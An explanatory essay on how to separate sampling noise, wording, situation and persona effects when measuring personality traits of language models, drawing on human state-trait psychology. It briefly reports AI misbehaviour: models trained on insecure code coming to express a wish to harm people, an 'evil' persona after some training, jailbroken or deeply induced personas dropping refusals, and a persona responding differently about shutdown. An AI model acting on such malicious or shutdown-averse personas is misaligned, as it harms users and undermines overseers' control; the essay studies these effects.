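# Separating Context Effects from Persona Differences in Language Model Trait Assessments

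## What a trait assessment of a language model measures, and why its scores vary

A trait assessment assigns a number, called the trait score, to a disposition such as agreeableness, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. Psychologists built these assessments for people, but researchers now also give them to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They do this because a model's character affects how useful and safe it is, and because some social scientists use models in place of human respondents. The scores are unstable. The same model can look agreeable in one test and disagreeable in the next, and interpreting either result requires knowing what caused the difference.

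A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software either draws a token at random according to those probabilities or takes the most probable one. A setting called temperature controls how much the random draws vary. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in their review of the field, *Large language model psychometrics*, that any evaluation has to account for this randomness. The model's internal parameters stay fixed during a test, so apart from small numerical differences between computers, two answers from one model can differ only because the preceding text or the random draw differed.

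The preceding text, or prompt, consists of the instructions, the conversation so far and the question. It may include a persona prompt, which is an instruction to play a character such as a nurse or a strict examiner. A persona is the coherent pattern of dispositions that the model enacts in a conversation, and a persona prompt does not always produce the intended one. Without a persona prompt, a chat model enacts the default assistant, the helpful character that developers train it to play after it has learned to predict text. The situation is what goes on in the conversation (its topic, its events, the other speakers), apart from the persona prompt and the test items.

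### From one answer to a trait score

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) shows how researchers give a questionnaire item to a model. The prompt starts with a preamble that contains a persona instruction, a short biography and the instruction to rate a statement. The statement comes next, followed by a postamble with the answer scale, on which 5 means "strongly agree". If the statement is "I sympathise with others' feelings" and the model generates "4", that answer is one data point on agreeableness. The study used two inventories, of 44 and 300 items, which cover the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers obtained many different response profiles by varying the biographies and the text around the items.

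The trait score is usually the average of the answers to a trait's items. A forward-keyed item, such as the one above, expresses the trait. A reverse-keyed item, such as "I insult people", expresses its opposite, so on a five-point scale the scorer subtracts the answer from 6 before averaging. A model that answers 4 to the statement about sympathy and 2 to the one about insults scores 4 on both. If it answers 4 to both, it has agreed with two statements that are hard to reconcile, and it scores 4 and 2. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, reports that models may endorse both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

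Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, built a measurement model around such contradictions. They write the answer of respondent *i* to item *j* as

*x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *k*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *m*) + *b*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the trait, and *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Response bias, *b*, is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the item's content, and *ε* is noise. The trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. Half the difference between the mean forward and mean reverse answers therefore estimates how far the trait lies from the midpoint, and the average of the two means, minus the midpoint, estimates the bias.

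Five of the 56 models in the study gave the same number for every item. If a model always answers 5, the formulas give it a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 2. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would have given this model the maximum agreeableness score of 5, and one with only reverse-keyed items would have given it a 1. Across all the models, bias made up 81 to 90% of the combined trait and bias variance, compared with 9 to 16% among people. These figures describe differences between models, each in its default state and without random sampling. They don't measure how much the personas of a single model differ.

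Besides using self-report, an assessor can place the model in a scenario and record what it chooses, for instance between a safe payment and a lottery. The model can also hold a conversation or write a story, which is then rated by a human observer or by a second language model, called a judge model. Response bias affects choices too. A model that favours the option labelled B will seem fond of risk if B is always the lottery. Meyer and colleagues found that on instruments keyed almost entirely in one direction, the answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, which would normally be taken as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments the correlation fell to about zero. The pattern held for both choice tasks and questionnaires.

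Ratings by others are also problematic because they may not agree with self-reports. Lin describes self-report scores that correlate only weakly with the personality users perceive when they work on a task with the model, but that track human raters' scores to some degree when the model writes a creative story.

Researchers disagree about what a model's trait score refers to. Ye and colleagues define a trait in a model as a systematic pattern of responses and make no claim about an underlying psychological state. Lin uses a stricter, causal account of validity, in which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in it produce changes in the score. A model may endorse "I worry about the future" without having anything that corresponds to human worry. Ye and colleagues' definition is enough for tracing variation in scores to its sources, provided that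 the pattern recurs and is not merely a preference for one end of the scale.

### One drop, four causes

Suppose the model that gave 4 to "I sympathise with others' feelings" later gives 2. The assessor may have sent the identical prompt again and got a different random draw, which is sampling noise. The answer options may have been labelled with letters instead of numbers, which is a wording effect. Lin describes a case in which many of the moral preferences of GPT models reversed when researchers relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". The user may have quarrelled with the model before the test, which changed the situation. Or a persona prompt may have told the model to play a strict examiner. The assessor would record the same 2 whichever of these happened, and could not identify the cause from that score alone.

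### States and traits in psychology

Psychologists ran into a similar problem with people. They distinguish a trait, which is an enduring tendency, from a state, which has the same content but lasts a shorter time. In *The Dynamics of Personality*, Revelle and Wilt give "How happy do you feel right now?" as an example of a question about a state and "Are you normally happy?" as one about a trait. Because behaviour changes so much with the situation, some psychologists concluded that traits do not exist, and the resulting "person-situation debate" lasted decades.

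William Fleeson, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, proposed in 2001 that a trait be treated as the distribution of a person's states. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) describes the method. Participants carry handheld computers for a few weeks and, several times a day, rate how extraverted or agreeable they have just been on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person's ratings form a frequency distribution for each trait. People routinely use the whole scale, and a typical person's ratings vary more between occasions than average ratings vary between people. Behaviour in one situation predicts behaviour in a different one poorly, with correlations no higher than about .3 to .4, but people's averages in one week correlate with their averages in another at around .9.

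Fleeson concluded that both sides of the debate had been right, because a person's trait predicts their behavior poorly over the next hour but very well over the next few weeks. On this view, an agreeable person is more likely than others to be in polite and compassionate states, rather than having a fixed level of agreeableness (Wilt and Revelle, 2022, *It's About Time*).

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) similarly suggests defining a model's personality by both the mean and the variance of its questionnaire scores, which were roughly normally distributed over repeated runs. The resemblance to Fleeson's distributions is partly superficial, though, because his participants went to seminars and parties between ratings. If an assessor runs one questionnaire repeatedly with an unchanged prompt, the spread comes from sampling noise rather than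 changes in situation. A distribution of a model's scores becomes comparable to a distribution of states only when the situations vary too.

Steyer and colleagues developed latent state-trait theory, which separates these two kinds of spread. *A Theory of States and Traits—Revised* starts from the premise that observations are fallible and never happen "in a situational vacuum". *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* sets out the definitions of states and traits as expected values. Let *Y* be the observed score, *P* the person and *S* the situation.

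- The latent state is E(*Y* | *P*, *S*), the average score this person would get if one could measure them over and over in this situation.
- The latent trait is E(*Y* | *P*), the person's average over situations as well.
- The state residual is the latent state minus the latent trait.
- The error is the observed score minus the latent state.

Adding the pieces back together gives

*Y* = trait + state residual + error

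### Two colleagues at work and at a party

Suppose observers rate the extraversion of two colleagues, Mara and Jonas, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rate each colleague many times in each place and average the ratings. The numbers are invented.

| | At work | At a party | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Jonas | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Between-person variation is the spread of people's averages, here 3.8 for Mara and 2.8 for Jonas. Within-person variation is the spread of one person's own scores. Mara's scores differ by 1.6 points between the two places, and Jonas's by 0.8. If work and parties were the only situations and counted equally, Mara's trait would be 3.8 and her state residual at the party would be +0.8. An observer who catches her mid-story there and gives her 4.9 adds an error of +0.3, so that 4.9 = 3.8 + 0.8 + 0.3.

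The party raised both colleagues' scores, by 1.2 points on average. Mara's score rose 0.4 more than that and Jonas's 0.4 less, and these individual deviations are the person-by-situation interaction. The state residual combines them with the shared rise. Tinhof and Mayer (2025), in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, explain that separating the two requires "fixed" situations, which the researcher defines in advance and which are comparable for everyone. In their example, 425 people filled in a personality questionnaire once for everyday life and once for their behaviour on the internet, then did both again about 11 days later. This is laborious with people, but with a language model the experimenter writes the situation and can present it word for word to every persona.

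### From persons to personas

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, apply the decomposition to simulated populations, in which a model plays many people from written profiles. They divide behaviour into a person's stable attributes, the identity that a context evokes (employee, parent, friend), the situation and noise. They point out that a persona with a fixed profile still behaves differently across situations, because the model responds to the situation directly. They also cite an experiment by Han and colleagues in which one personality prompt had different effects in four conversational settings. Earlier work mostly ignored such variation. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) criticises persona research in language processing for assuming, in effect, that nearly all variation lies between persons.

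The analogy is imperfect because a model has no body by which to track a persona across contexts. Mara is clearly the same person at work and at the party, even if her scores differ. But all of a model's personas run on the same parameters, and later text can bring out a different one without any explicit sign. If the model responds less warmly after a quarrel, it may still be enacting the default assistant, or it may have begun to enact a different, more hostile character.

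Interpreting a trait score requires knowing how much of the variation comes from sampling, wording, the situation and the persona. For example, two personas whose averages are half a point apart are hard to distinguish if each persona's scores vary by a whole point.

Traits may not correlate in the same way within one persona as they do between personas. In people, the two correlations can match. More extraverted people are happier on average, and *An Intraindividual Process Approach to the Relationship Between Extraversion and Positive Affect* (Fleeson, Malanos and Achille, 2002) found that each of 42 students, who made reports five times a day for 13 days, was happier when acting more extraverted. Such a match holds in general only under a condition that statisticians call ergodicity, which can't be assumed for a language model.

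And when a score has changed, does the new score still come from the same persona?

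## Deciding what counts as one individual

Whether two scores come from the same persona depends on what counts as one individual. Psychologists can count each human body as one individual, but an assessor of a language model has to choose a unit. Depending on that choice, the same differences in scores can count as variation within individuals or between them.

Suppose a model takes part in two conversations. Each begins with the default assistant, and a hostile persona replaces it after the user starts an argument. The assessor measures agreeableness twice before the argument and twice after it. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the assessor knows which persona is active.

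| | Default assistant | Hostile persona |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | 4.2, 3.8 | 2.2, 1.8 |
| Conversation B | 4.6, 4.2 | 2.6, 2.2 |

The eight scores average 3.2, and their variance (the average squared distance from that mean) is 1.08. The choice of unit changes how this variance is divided, but not its total.

| Unit | Number of units | Variance between units | Variance within units |
|---|---|---|---|
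| The model's weights | 1 | 0 | 1.08 |
| A single conversation | 2 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| The persona within a conversation | 4 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| The persona across conversations | 2 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

About 96% of the variance lies within individuals if each conversation counts as one individual, but between individuals if each persona within a conversation counts as one.

Philosophers discuss the same units for a different reason. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which of them would be the mind if language models have minds at all. An assessor needs much less than a mind, only a unit whose answers form a recurring pattern. But two of the criteria they take from the philosopher David Chalmers matter for a trait as well: the unit should persist through a conversation, and its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent. (The others are that it should itself process the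 inputs and produce the outputs, that it should really have the quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires it appears to have, and that it should be a single system.)

### The model's weights

A model's weights, its internal parameters, are easy to identify, and any comparison of one model with another, such as Meyer and colleagues' study, treats each set of weights as one individual. Under this definition, all the variation that a single model shows, including the difference between its personas, is within-individual.

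Beckmann and Butlin summarise Chalmers's three objections to this choice: a model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between contexts for any single characterisation to fit. Only the last is a serious problem for trait scores. In the example, the model's average is 3.2, but it never scored between 2.6 and 3.8. The average would be more informative if developers managed to train a model with only one persona left, in which case, as Beckmann and Butlin point out, the model and the persona would coincide.

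Using hardware to decide what counts as one individual does not help, because a provider may process successive messages of one conversation in different data centres, and a single processor may serve many conversations at once.

### A single conversation

A "virtual instance" is the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to an online shopping cart, which customers can use reliably although no single machine contains it. If we count each virtual instance as one individual, changes from one turn to the next occur within an individual, and so does a change of persona partway through the conversation.

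Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers a similar unit, the thread, which is held together by the memory of the conversation. The two views differ when a provider hands a conversation from one model to another. On the thread view the individual survives, whereas Beckmann and Butlin count two individuals, because the new model cannot use the intermediate results that the old one stored for every token it read or wrote and used to generate later tokens. The new model has to compute its own results from the transcript, so any plans for later text that the old results contained may be lost. An assessor can avoid the problem by using the same model throughout.

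Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that the lasting individual a user seems to be talking to is an illusion. A model computes each token in a separate forward pass, and Birch holds that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one pass with the next. He considers this far too little to carry memories, beliefs or character forward. Keeling and Street (2026) call this position illusionism about characters and argue against it in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*.

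Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored intermediate results connect the passes much more richly than Birch thinks. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the prediction that follows 100 tokens draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying a signal of 128 numbers. Some of these signals resemble intentions. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" was active before the model began the line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

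This reply has a weakness, because Beckmann and Butlin also explain that when a conversation moves to another server, the same model usually rebuilds its stored results from the transcript, with only tiny numerical differences. If the transcript and the weights are enough to restore everything, Birch can say that they were the only connection all along. The dispute matters little for measurement, though, since an agreeable pattern of answers can recur even if no lasting subject produces it. Rebuilding also lets an assessor restore the same conversation many times and give each copy a different test item, so that one answer cannot influence the next.

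Treating each conversation as a separate individual creates two problems. If an assessor runs a questionnaire twenty times, each time in a fresh conversation with an identical prompt, the result is twenty virtual instances, and the spread of their scores would count as variation between individuals even though it is only sampling noise. A single virtual instance may also lack coherence, since users can "jailbreak" a model (talk it out of its trained restrictions) so that it behaves as if it had suddenly acquired a new character.

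### The persona within a conversation

Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider an "instance-persona view", on which an individual is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. They illustrate it with a character that Chalmers calls Aura. Chalmers regularly receives emails from people who believe they have brought out a conscious being through long conversations with a language model. On this view, a conversation that starts with the default assistant and ends with Aura contains two individuals. Only fluctuations while one persona is active, which resemble a person's moods, count as variation within an individual.

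This makes the units more coherent and lets an observer predict their behavior more accurately. Someone who assumes the assistant is still there will be wrong about how Aura responds to a question about being shut down.

Human cases, however, suggest that a change in character does not create a new individual. After an iron rod passed through his head, the railroad worker Phineas Gage, who had been responsible and well liked, became impulsive and difficult. People who knew him said that he was no longer Gage, but hardly anyone concludes that he died and another person took his place. Beckmann and Butlin answer that we track a human being by the body, and that a model has no counterpart to it. They find it harder to answer the point that Gage kept his memories. A persona that appears in the middle of a conversation likewise has access to everything that went before, so if it were a new individual,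 it would begin its existence already connected to someone else's mental life. Some preliminary evidence from the model's activations also suggests that the persona is not active while the model reads the user's messages, in which case the individual would exist only intermittently.

In practice, the change from the assistant to Aura may take many turns, so an assessor also has to decide where one ends and the other begins. That decision affects how much of the variance they attribute to context and how much to persona.

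### The persona across conversations

The "model-persona view" rejoins these segments. On this view, the individual is the set of mechanisms in a running model that are at work whenever a given persona is active, so every appearance of Aura in the same model is an appearance of one individual. Suppose a user grows attached to Aura, loses the account, and elicits the same character in a new conversation. Beckmann and Butlin find it natural to say that the user has, to some extent, recovered the old Aura.

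The obvious objection to counting the two conversations as one individual is that they share no memories. One Aura may even believe something that another, talking to a different user at the same time, believes is false. Beckmann and Butlin consider the lack of connection a significant disadvantage, but they think the contradiction is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since different experiences explain the difference in both cases.

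The view also requires that personas be distinct enough to recognise. If the assistant shaded gradually into Aura and Aura into a hundred other characters, any boundary between them would be arbitrary. Beckmann and Butlin hypothesise that a model has a few stable regions that it tends to return to and resists leaving. They see partial evidence for three: the assistant, Aura, and an "evil" persona that appears after some kinds of training. Much of this evidence comes from the model's activations.

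For trait scores, the persona across conversations is the most useful of these units. If a trait is a distribution of states, as Fleeson proposed, the assessor needs many observations of the same persona, and those can come from conversations that share no memory. Differences between conversations and between repeated runs then count as variation within a persona. However, the assessor must be able to recognise the persona each time.

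### Whether the default assistant is special

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a simulator that can play an endless range of characters, or simulacra. They credit the idea to the writer Janus, who set it out in 2022. On this view, a model maintains a distribution of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one, and each new piece of text narrows the distribution.

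Shanahan and colleagues compare the way a language model plays characters to a game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and answers questions about it. A model told to do the same doesn't commit to an object, and only generates answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits those answers equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think that characters work in the same way, and that the model is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice beneath the characters.

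Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, also start from a model that has learned to simulate many characters, but they single out one, the Assistant. In their formal statement, the first phase of training produces a distribution over personas, and later training updates it. Each later training example counts as evidence about the Assistant. It raises the probability of personas that would have given the response it contains and lowers that of the others. The result is a narrower distribution over versions of the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the trained model behaves.

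This explains why models trained to write insecure code in reply to simple programming tasks also began to express a desire to harm people. The two behaviours have little in common as tasks, but a person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. Training on the sabotage therefore makes a malicious Assistant more probable. When the user's prompt explicitly asked for insecure code, writing it was no longer a sign of malice, and the same training did not have this effect.

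The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to the base model, before the training that produces the default assistant. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is the same in every context or accounts for everything a model does. The two groups still disagree about whether later training makes the assistant more stable than the other characters.

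*On the functional self of LLMs* distinguishes three possibilities, each with consequences for measurement. If a model has no consistent self, the default assistant is one persona among many, and there is no special reason to treat its average score as the model's. If the model has fully internalised the assistant, a prompted villain may be the assistant playing a role, and the difference between the two would be variation within one persona. If the model has a self that differs from the assistant, tests of the assistant could miss it.

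### The selection formula

A short formula separates the choice of persona from the behaviour of the persona chosen. Let *x* be the context, including any persona prompt, *z* the persona and *y* the answer. Then

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *q*(*z* | *x*) *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*), summed over all personas *z*

Here *q*(*z* | *x*) is the probability that context *x* brings out persona *z*, and *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that persona *z* gives answer *y* in context *x*. A persona switch is a change in *q*, and a state change is a change in *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) with *z* fixed.

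The average score is the sum of the personas' averages, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that before a quarrel the default assistant is active in 90% of conversations and averages 4.2 for agreeableness, while a hostile persona is active in the other 10% and averages 2.2. The overall average is 0.9 × 4.2 + 0.1 × 2.2 = 4.0. After the quarrel it is 3.0, which could have come about in either of these ways:

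| | Probability of assistant | Assistant's average | Probability of hostile persona | Hostile persona's average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the quarrel | 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| After, if personas switch | 0.4 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| After, if states change | 0.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The full set of scores contains more information than the average. After a switch the scores should cluster around 4.2 and 2.2, and after a state change most should lie near 3.2. But the full set still does not identify *z*. Suppose a model answers an item with 4 in half the conversations and with 2 in the other half. It may have one persona that gives either answer with equal probability, or two equally probable personas, one of which always answers 4 and the other always 2. The formula fits the data perfectly under either assumption, and it can fit any other data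 too, because one can always assume a single persona that accounts for the whole spread, or a separate persona for every possible answer.

Asking a second item in each conversation helps only a little. It can distinguish two fixed personas from one persona that answers at random, because only the random one would give both a 4 and a 2 in the same conversation, which it would do half the time. But it can't distinguish two fixed personas from one persona whose mood is set at the start of the conversation and lasts until the end. Any test for a switch between personas therefore relies on an assumption about what stays constant in a persona when its state changes.

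Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R²A*, write the formula as an integral:

*π*(*τ* | *x*, *p*) = ∫ *q*(*z* | *x*, *p*) *P*(*τ* | *x*, *z*) d*z*

They call *q* "Persona Selection" and *P* "Persona Realization". *τ* is the complete output, and *p* is the persona prompt, which they separate from the rest of the context. They assume that, given the rest of the context, the prompt affects the output only through *z*. They do not claim that selection and realization are separate parts of the model.

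Their *z* is also continuous, and it represents a persona as it applies to the task at hand rather than the whole persona. An assistant that is patient with a beginner and curt with an expert might therefore have two values of *z*. A state change would then alter *q* too, so we could no longer equate a change in *q* with a switch. We can equate them only if *z* stands for the whole persona and the effects of the situation enter through *x*.

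### Persona prompts and enacted personas

An assessor cannot observe *z*, and the persona prompt may be a poor substitute for it because the same prompt could bring out different persona states on different tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested a prompt describing an accountable professional who asks for missing information, admits when a task is not feasible, questions faulty premises and changes position only when the evidence warrants it. The prompt improved performance on some tasks, made little difference on others and reduced it on several. They attribute this variation to the task affecting both which persona state the prompt brings out and how useful that state is. The scores alone are not enough to separate these two effects, because a single unchanged persona could also suit some tasks better than others.

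Prompted characters may also be shallow. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish surface roles from the deeper personas beneath them. They cite work by Berczi and Kim in which a helpful assistant playing Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, still refused harmful requests, while a more deeply induced Voldemort did not. An assessor who labels both "Voldemort" has treated two personas as one. Conversely, a persona such as Aura can appear without a prompt describing it.

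Such mismatches distort the division of variance. Suppose a prompt to play a strict examiner produces the examiner in 70% of conversations and the default assistant in the other 30%. If the examiner averages 2.2 and the assistant 4.2, conversations with this prompt average 0.7 × 2.2 + 0.3 × 4.2 = 2.8. This is 1.4 points below the average for conversations that have no persona prompt and always produce the assistant, although the personas themselves differ by 2 points. The mixture also adds 0.7 × 0.3 × 2² = 0.84 to the variance among conversations with the examiner prompt. An assessor who sorts the scores by prompt would count this as variation within the examiner, although it comes from the difference between the examiner and the assistant.

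## Laying out personas, situations, wordings and repeats

An assessor can divide the variation in trait scores among its sources only by varying each source independently of the others. Suppose a nurse persona scores 4.4 for agreeableness after a friendly chat, and a strict examiner persona scores 2.4 after a quarrel. The 2-point gap could come from the personas, the conversations or both. The two influences are confounded, and repeating the same two tests would never separate them.

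The solution is to put both personas through both conversations. The numbers are invented.

| | After a friendly chat | After a quarrel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Examiner | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Half of the original gap comes from the persona and half from the conversation. The quarrel lowers the examiner's score by 1.2 points but the nurse's by only 0.8, and this difference is a persona-by-situation interaction.

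This design is crossed, which means every persona is assessed in every situation. In a nested design, each situation occurs with only one persona. For example, if the nurse has six conversations on a hospital ward and the examiner has six in a school, the assessor can measure how much each persona's scores vary between conversations, but not how much of that variation the two personas would share. Any difference between their averages may also be due to the settings rather than the personas.

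Lin describes a study of cultural differences in which researchers prompted simulated Chinese subjects in Chinese and simulated Americans in English. This confounded culture with language, so either could have produced the differences they found. To cross the two, the researchers needed only to prompt each group in the other language as well.

### A layout with 1,200 questionnaires

A trait study might use 10 personas, 6 situations, 4 wordings of the questionnaire and 5 repeats. Crossing the first three factors gives 240 combinations, or cells, and running each cell five times gives 1,200 questionnaires. If the questionnaire is a 44-item inventory and the assessor asks each item separately, the study takes 52,800 calls to the model. That is not many for this field. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), evaluating one model on one simulated population took 300,000 queries.

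| Factor | What it makes estimable | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 personas | How far the personas' averages differ | Any comparison between personas |
| 6 situations | The effect of a situation on all personas, and each persona's own reaction to it | Whether a persona's score holds outside one situation |
| 4 wordings | The effect of rephrasing the test, and whether it differs between personas | Whether a difference between personas depends on one phrasing |
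| 5 repeats | Sampling noise | The distinction between noise and effects specific to one cell |

It helps to include a neutral situation as a reference point for the others. *PTCBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how stable models' personality scores are, compares six locations and six events with a neutral baseline averaged over five trials.

Repeating a question in the same words cannot replace asking it in different words. A model that always takes the most probable token may give the same answer to every repeat but a different one when the question is rephrased. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulates a judge model whose ratings have no randomness once the phrasing of its instructions is fixed. The design is crossed, so the judge rates each of 210 responses under all three phrasings. The true variance due to phrasing was 0.175, and this design recovered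 0.177 on average. Repeating a single phrasing would have shown none of this variance.

Varying the wording cannot replace repeated runs either. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that with only one sample per prompt, any difference between two prompts could be sampling noise. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures sensitivity to rewording, runs each wording of each item once, so it reports its wording component only as an upper bound.

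*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analyses how far people's answers deviate from the average answer to each question. Because participants had answered more than once, the researchers could estimate that 61.2% of the variance in these deviations was stable and 38.8% was noise. If participants had answered only once, all of the variance could have been mistaken for individual differences.

### Separating a persona from its prompt

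The four wordings above are versions of the questionnaire. The persona prompt can also be worded in different ways, and if each persona has only one prompt, the assessor cannot separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the prompt's wording.

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, asked seven models to play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and wrote each persona prompt in three formats with the same content. One format described the symptoms in words such as "often", one gave them as ratings on a seven-point scale, and one reworded and reordered the description. The models then rated their own symptoms on a scale from 0 to 36.

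| | Description in words | Ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate persona | 21.1 | 15.1 | −6.0 |
| High persona | 28.2 | 30.1 | +1.9 |
| Gap between personas | 7.1 | 15.0 | |

The gap between the two personas was therefore twice as large in one format as in the other. Yet format accounted for only 0.5% of the variance in the researchers' analysis. Their statistical model included only each format's average effect across personas, so shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out, and the persona-specific part of the format effect ended up in the residual. Testing whether format affects personas differently requires a persona-by-format interaction term.

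The formats in this study are crossed with the personas, since all three formats are used with every persona. Free paraphrases are nested within personas, because the second version of the nurse prompt doesn't correspond to any particular version of the examiner prompt. In both designs, the assessor needs several wordings for each persona. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends at least three paraphrases, though for labelling texts rather than for personas.

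One of the ten personas should be the default assistant, because it provides baseline scores without a persona prompt. In the ADHD study, the models rated themselves at 14.7 with no persona prompt and 18.5 with the moderate one, so most of the moderate persona's score was present without the prompt. Ratings by judge models rose much more, from 2.2 to 15.6.

The default assistant has no persona prompt to paraphrase, so it has only one version, while each of the nine personas has three. This makes 28 versions in total, which require 3,360 questionnaires with five repeats or 1,344 with two.

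### Partial confounding in "Same Facts, Different Remedy"

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) shows what a study can and cannot separate when it has only one paraphrase per cell. The paper examines decisions on consumer complaints rather than traits. Its "personas" are the kinds of people whose writing styles the complaints imitate, not characters the deciding model plays.

Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles, which combined different ages, places, levels of education and socioeconomic status. A third model, Jev, then gave the probability of each of three remedies, one of which was money. It did so for all six orders of the options, which makes 432,000 scores, one per cell. In an analysis added after the main results were known, Priest divided the variance among versions of the same complaint as follows:

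| Source | Share of variance in the probability of a monetary remedy |
|---|---|
| Persona effects shared by both rewriting models | 1.6% |
| Differences between the two rewriting models | 47% |
| Effects specific to one complaint, persona and rewriting model | 39% |
| Option order and noise | 12% |

The 39% confounds wording effects with persona effects. Suppose GPT-4o-mini rewrites a complaint in the style of an older graduate, and this version is unusually likely to win money, while GPT-5-mini's version is not. GPT-4o-mini may have used a persuasive phrase by chance. Or it may portray older graduates in a way that consistently helps this complaint, which would be a persona effect. With only one rewrite per style from each model, the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

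The study would need a second rewrite of the same complaint, in the same style and by the same model. A persona effect should recur in that rewrite, but the effect of a chance phrase should not. Scoring the same text more often would only reduce the noise. Priest attributes most of the 39% to paraphrase, which is plausible, but the design can't confirm it.

A study with only one rewriting model would have been much more misleading. All versions of a complaint would have shared the 47%, so it would have disappeared from the comparison, and the 39% would have merged with the persona effects. Persona would then have appeared to explain about three-quarters of the remaining variance, by Priest's figures (40.6 of 53 percentage points). An assessor who writes one prompt per persona takes the same risk.

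Paraphrases also need checking, because one that turns a strict examiner into a hostile one no longer tests the effect of wording. When two other language models compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals, one flagged a material change of fact in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%.

### One conversation or many

An assessor can put all 44 items in one message, ask them one after another in a single conversation, or ask each in a separate copy of the conversation. The first option needs only 1,200 calls, but the model's earlier answers can influence its later ones in both the first and second options.

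Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, compared asking items in isolation with asking them in a continuous conversation, using seven models that have all since been superseded. The models generally answered more consistently in a conversation. When the researchers reworded the answer options, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same score under all three wordings for 12% of 120 isolated items and 70% of the items in a conversation.

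However, much of this consistency may come from the models imitating their own earlier answers. The models normally chose the neutral option two or three times in 120 items. When the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with the neutral option, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely.

*LLMs and Personalities* reports the opposite result, that keeping the conversation history made answers more variable. That study shuffled the questions, so the history may have differed from run to run, while Sandhan and colleagues kept the order constant when they measured consistency. This difference in ordering could explain the disagreement, but neither study tested that.

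Answers from separate copies can't influence each other, so separate copies are the better default for estimating an average. But when a persona prompt works only some of the time, some of the 44 copies may answer as the examiner and others as the default assistant, and the trait score will average over the two. A single conversation is more likely to stay with one persona, and it also preserves the correlation between answers, which is needed to test for a persona switch. An assessor can run part of the study both ways.

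If the items share a conversation, their order should be random. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B produced quite different trait profiles depending on the order, especially when the items for each trait were grouped together. But if every repeat uses a new order, the spread between repeats includes order effects as well as sampling noise. Running some orders twice makes it possible to separate the two.

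### Fixed and random factors

The assessor also has to decide whether to treat the ten personas as a fixed or random factor. A factor is fixed if the study is only about the levels it includes, and random if those levels are a sample from a larger set that the conclusions should cover. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats items and prompt wordings as random because others would have served equally well. He treats the model and the temperature as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately.

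By the same reasoning, ten personas drawn from a large collection of biographies are random, and ten characters that a company plans to release are fixed. The default assistant is fixed in both cases, so its score should be compared separately and left out of the estimate of how much personas vary in general. In the ADHD study, persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports. But the researchers had chosen low, moderate and high levels because they differ, so the figure doesn't estimate how much randomly drawn personas would differ.

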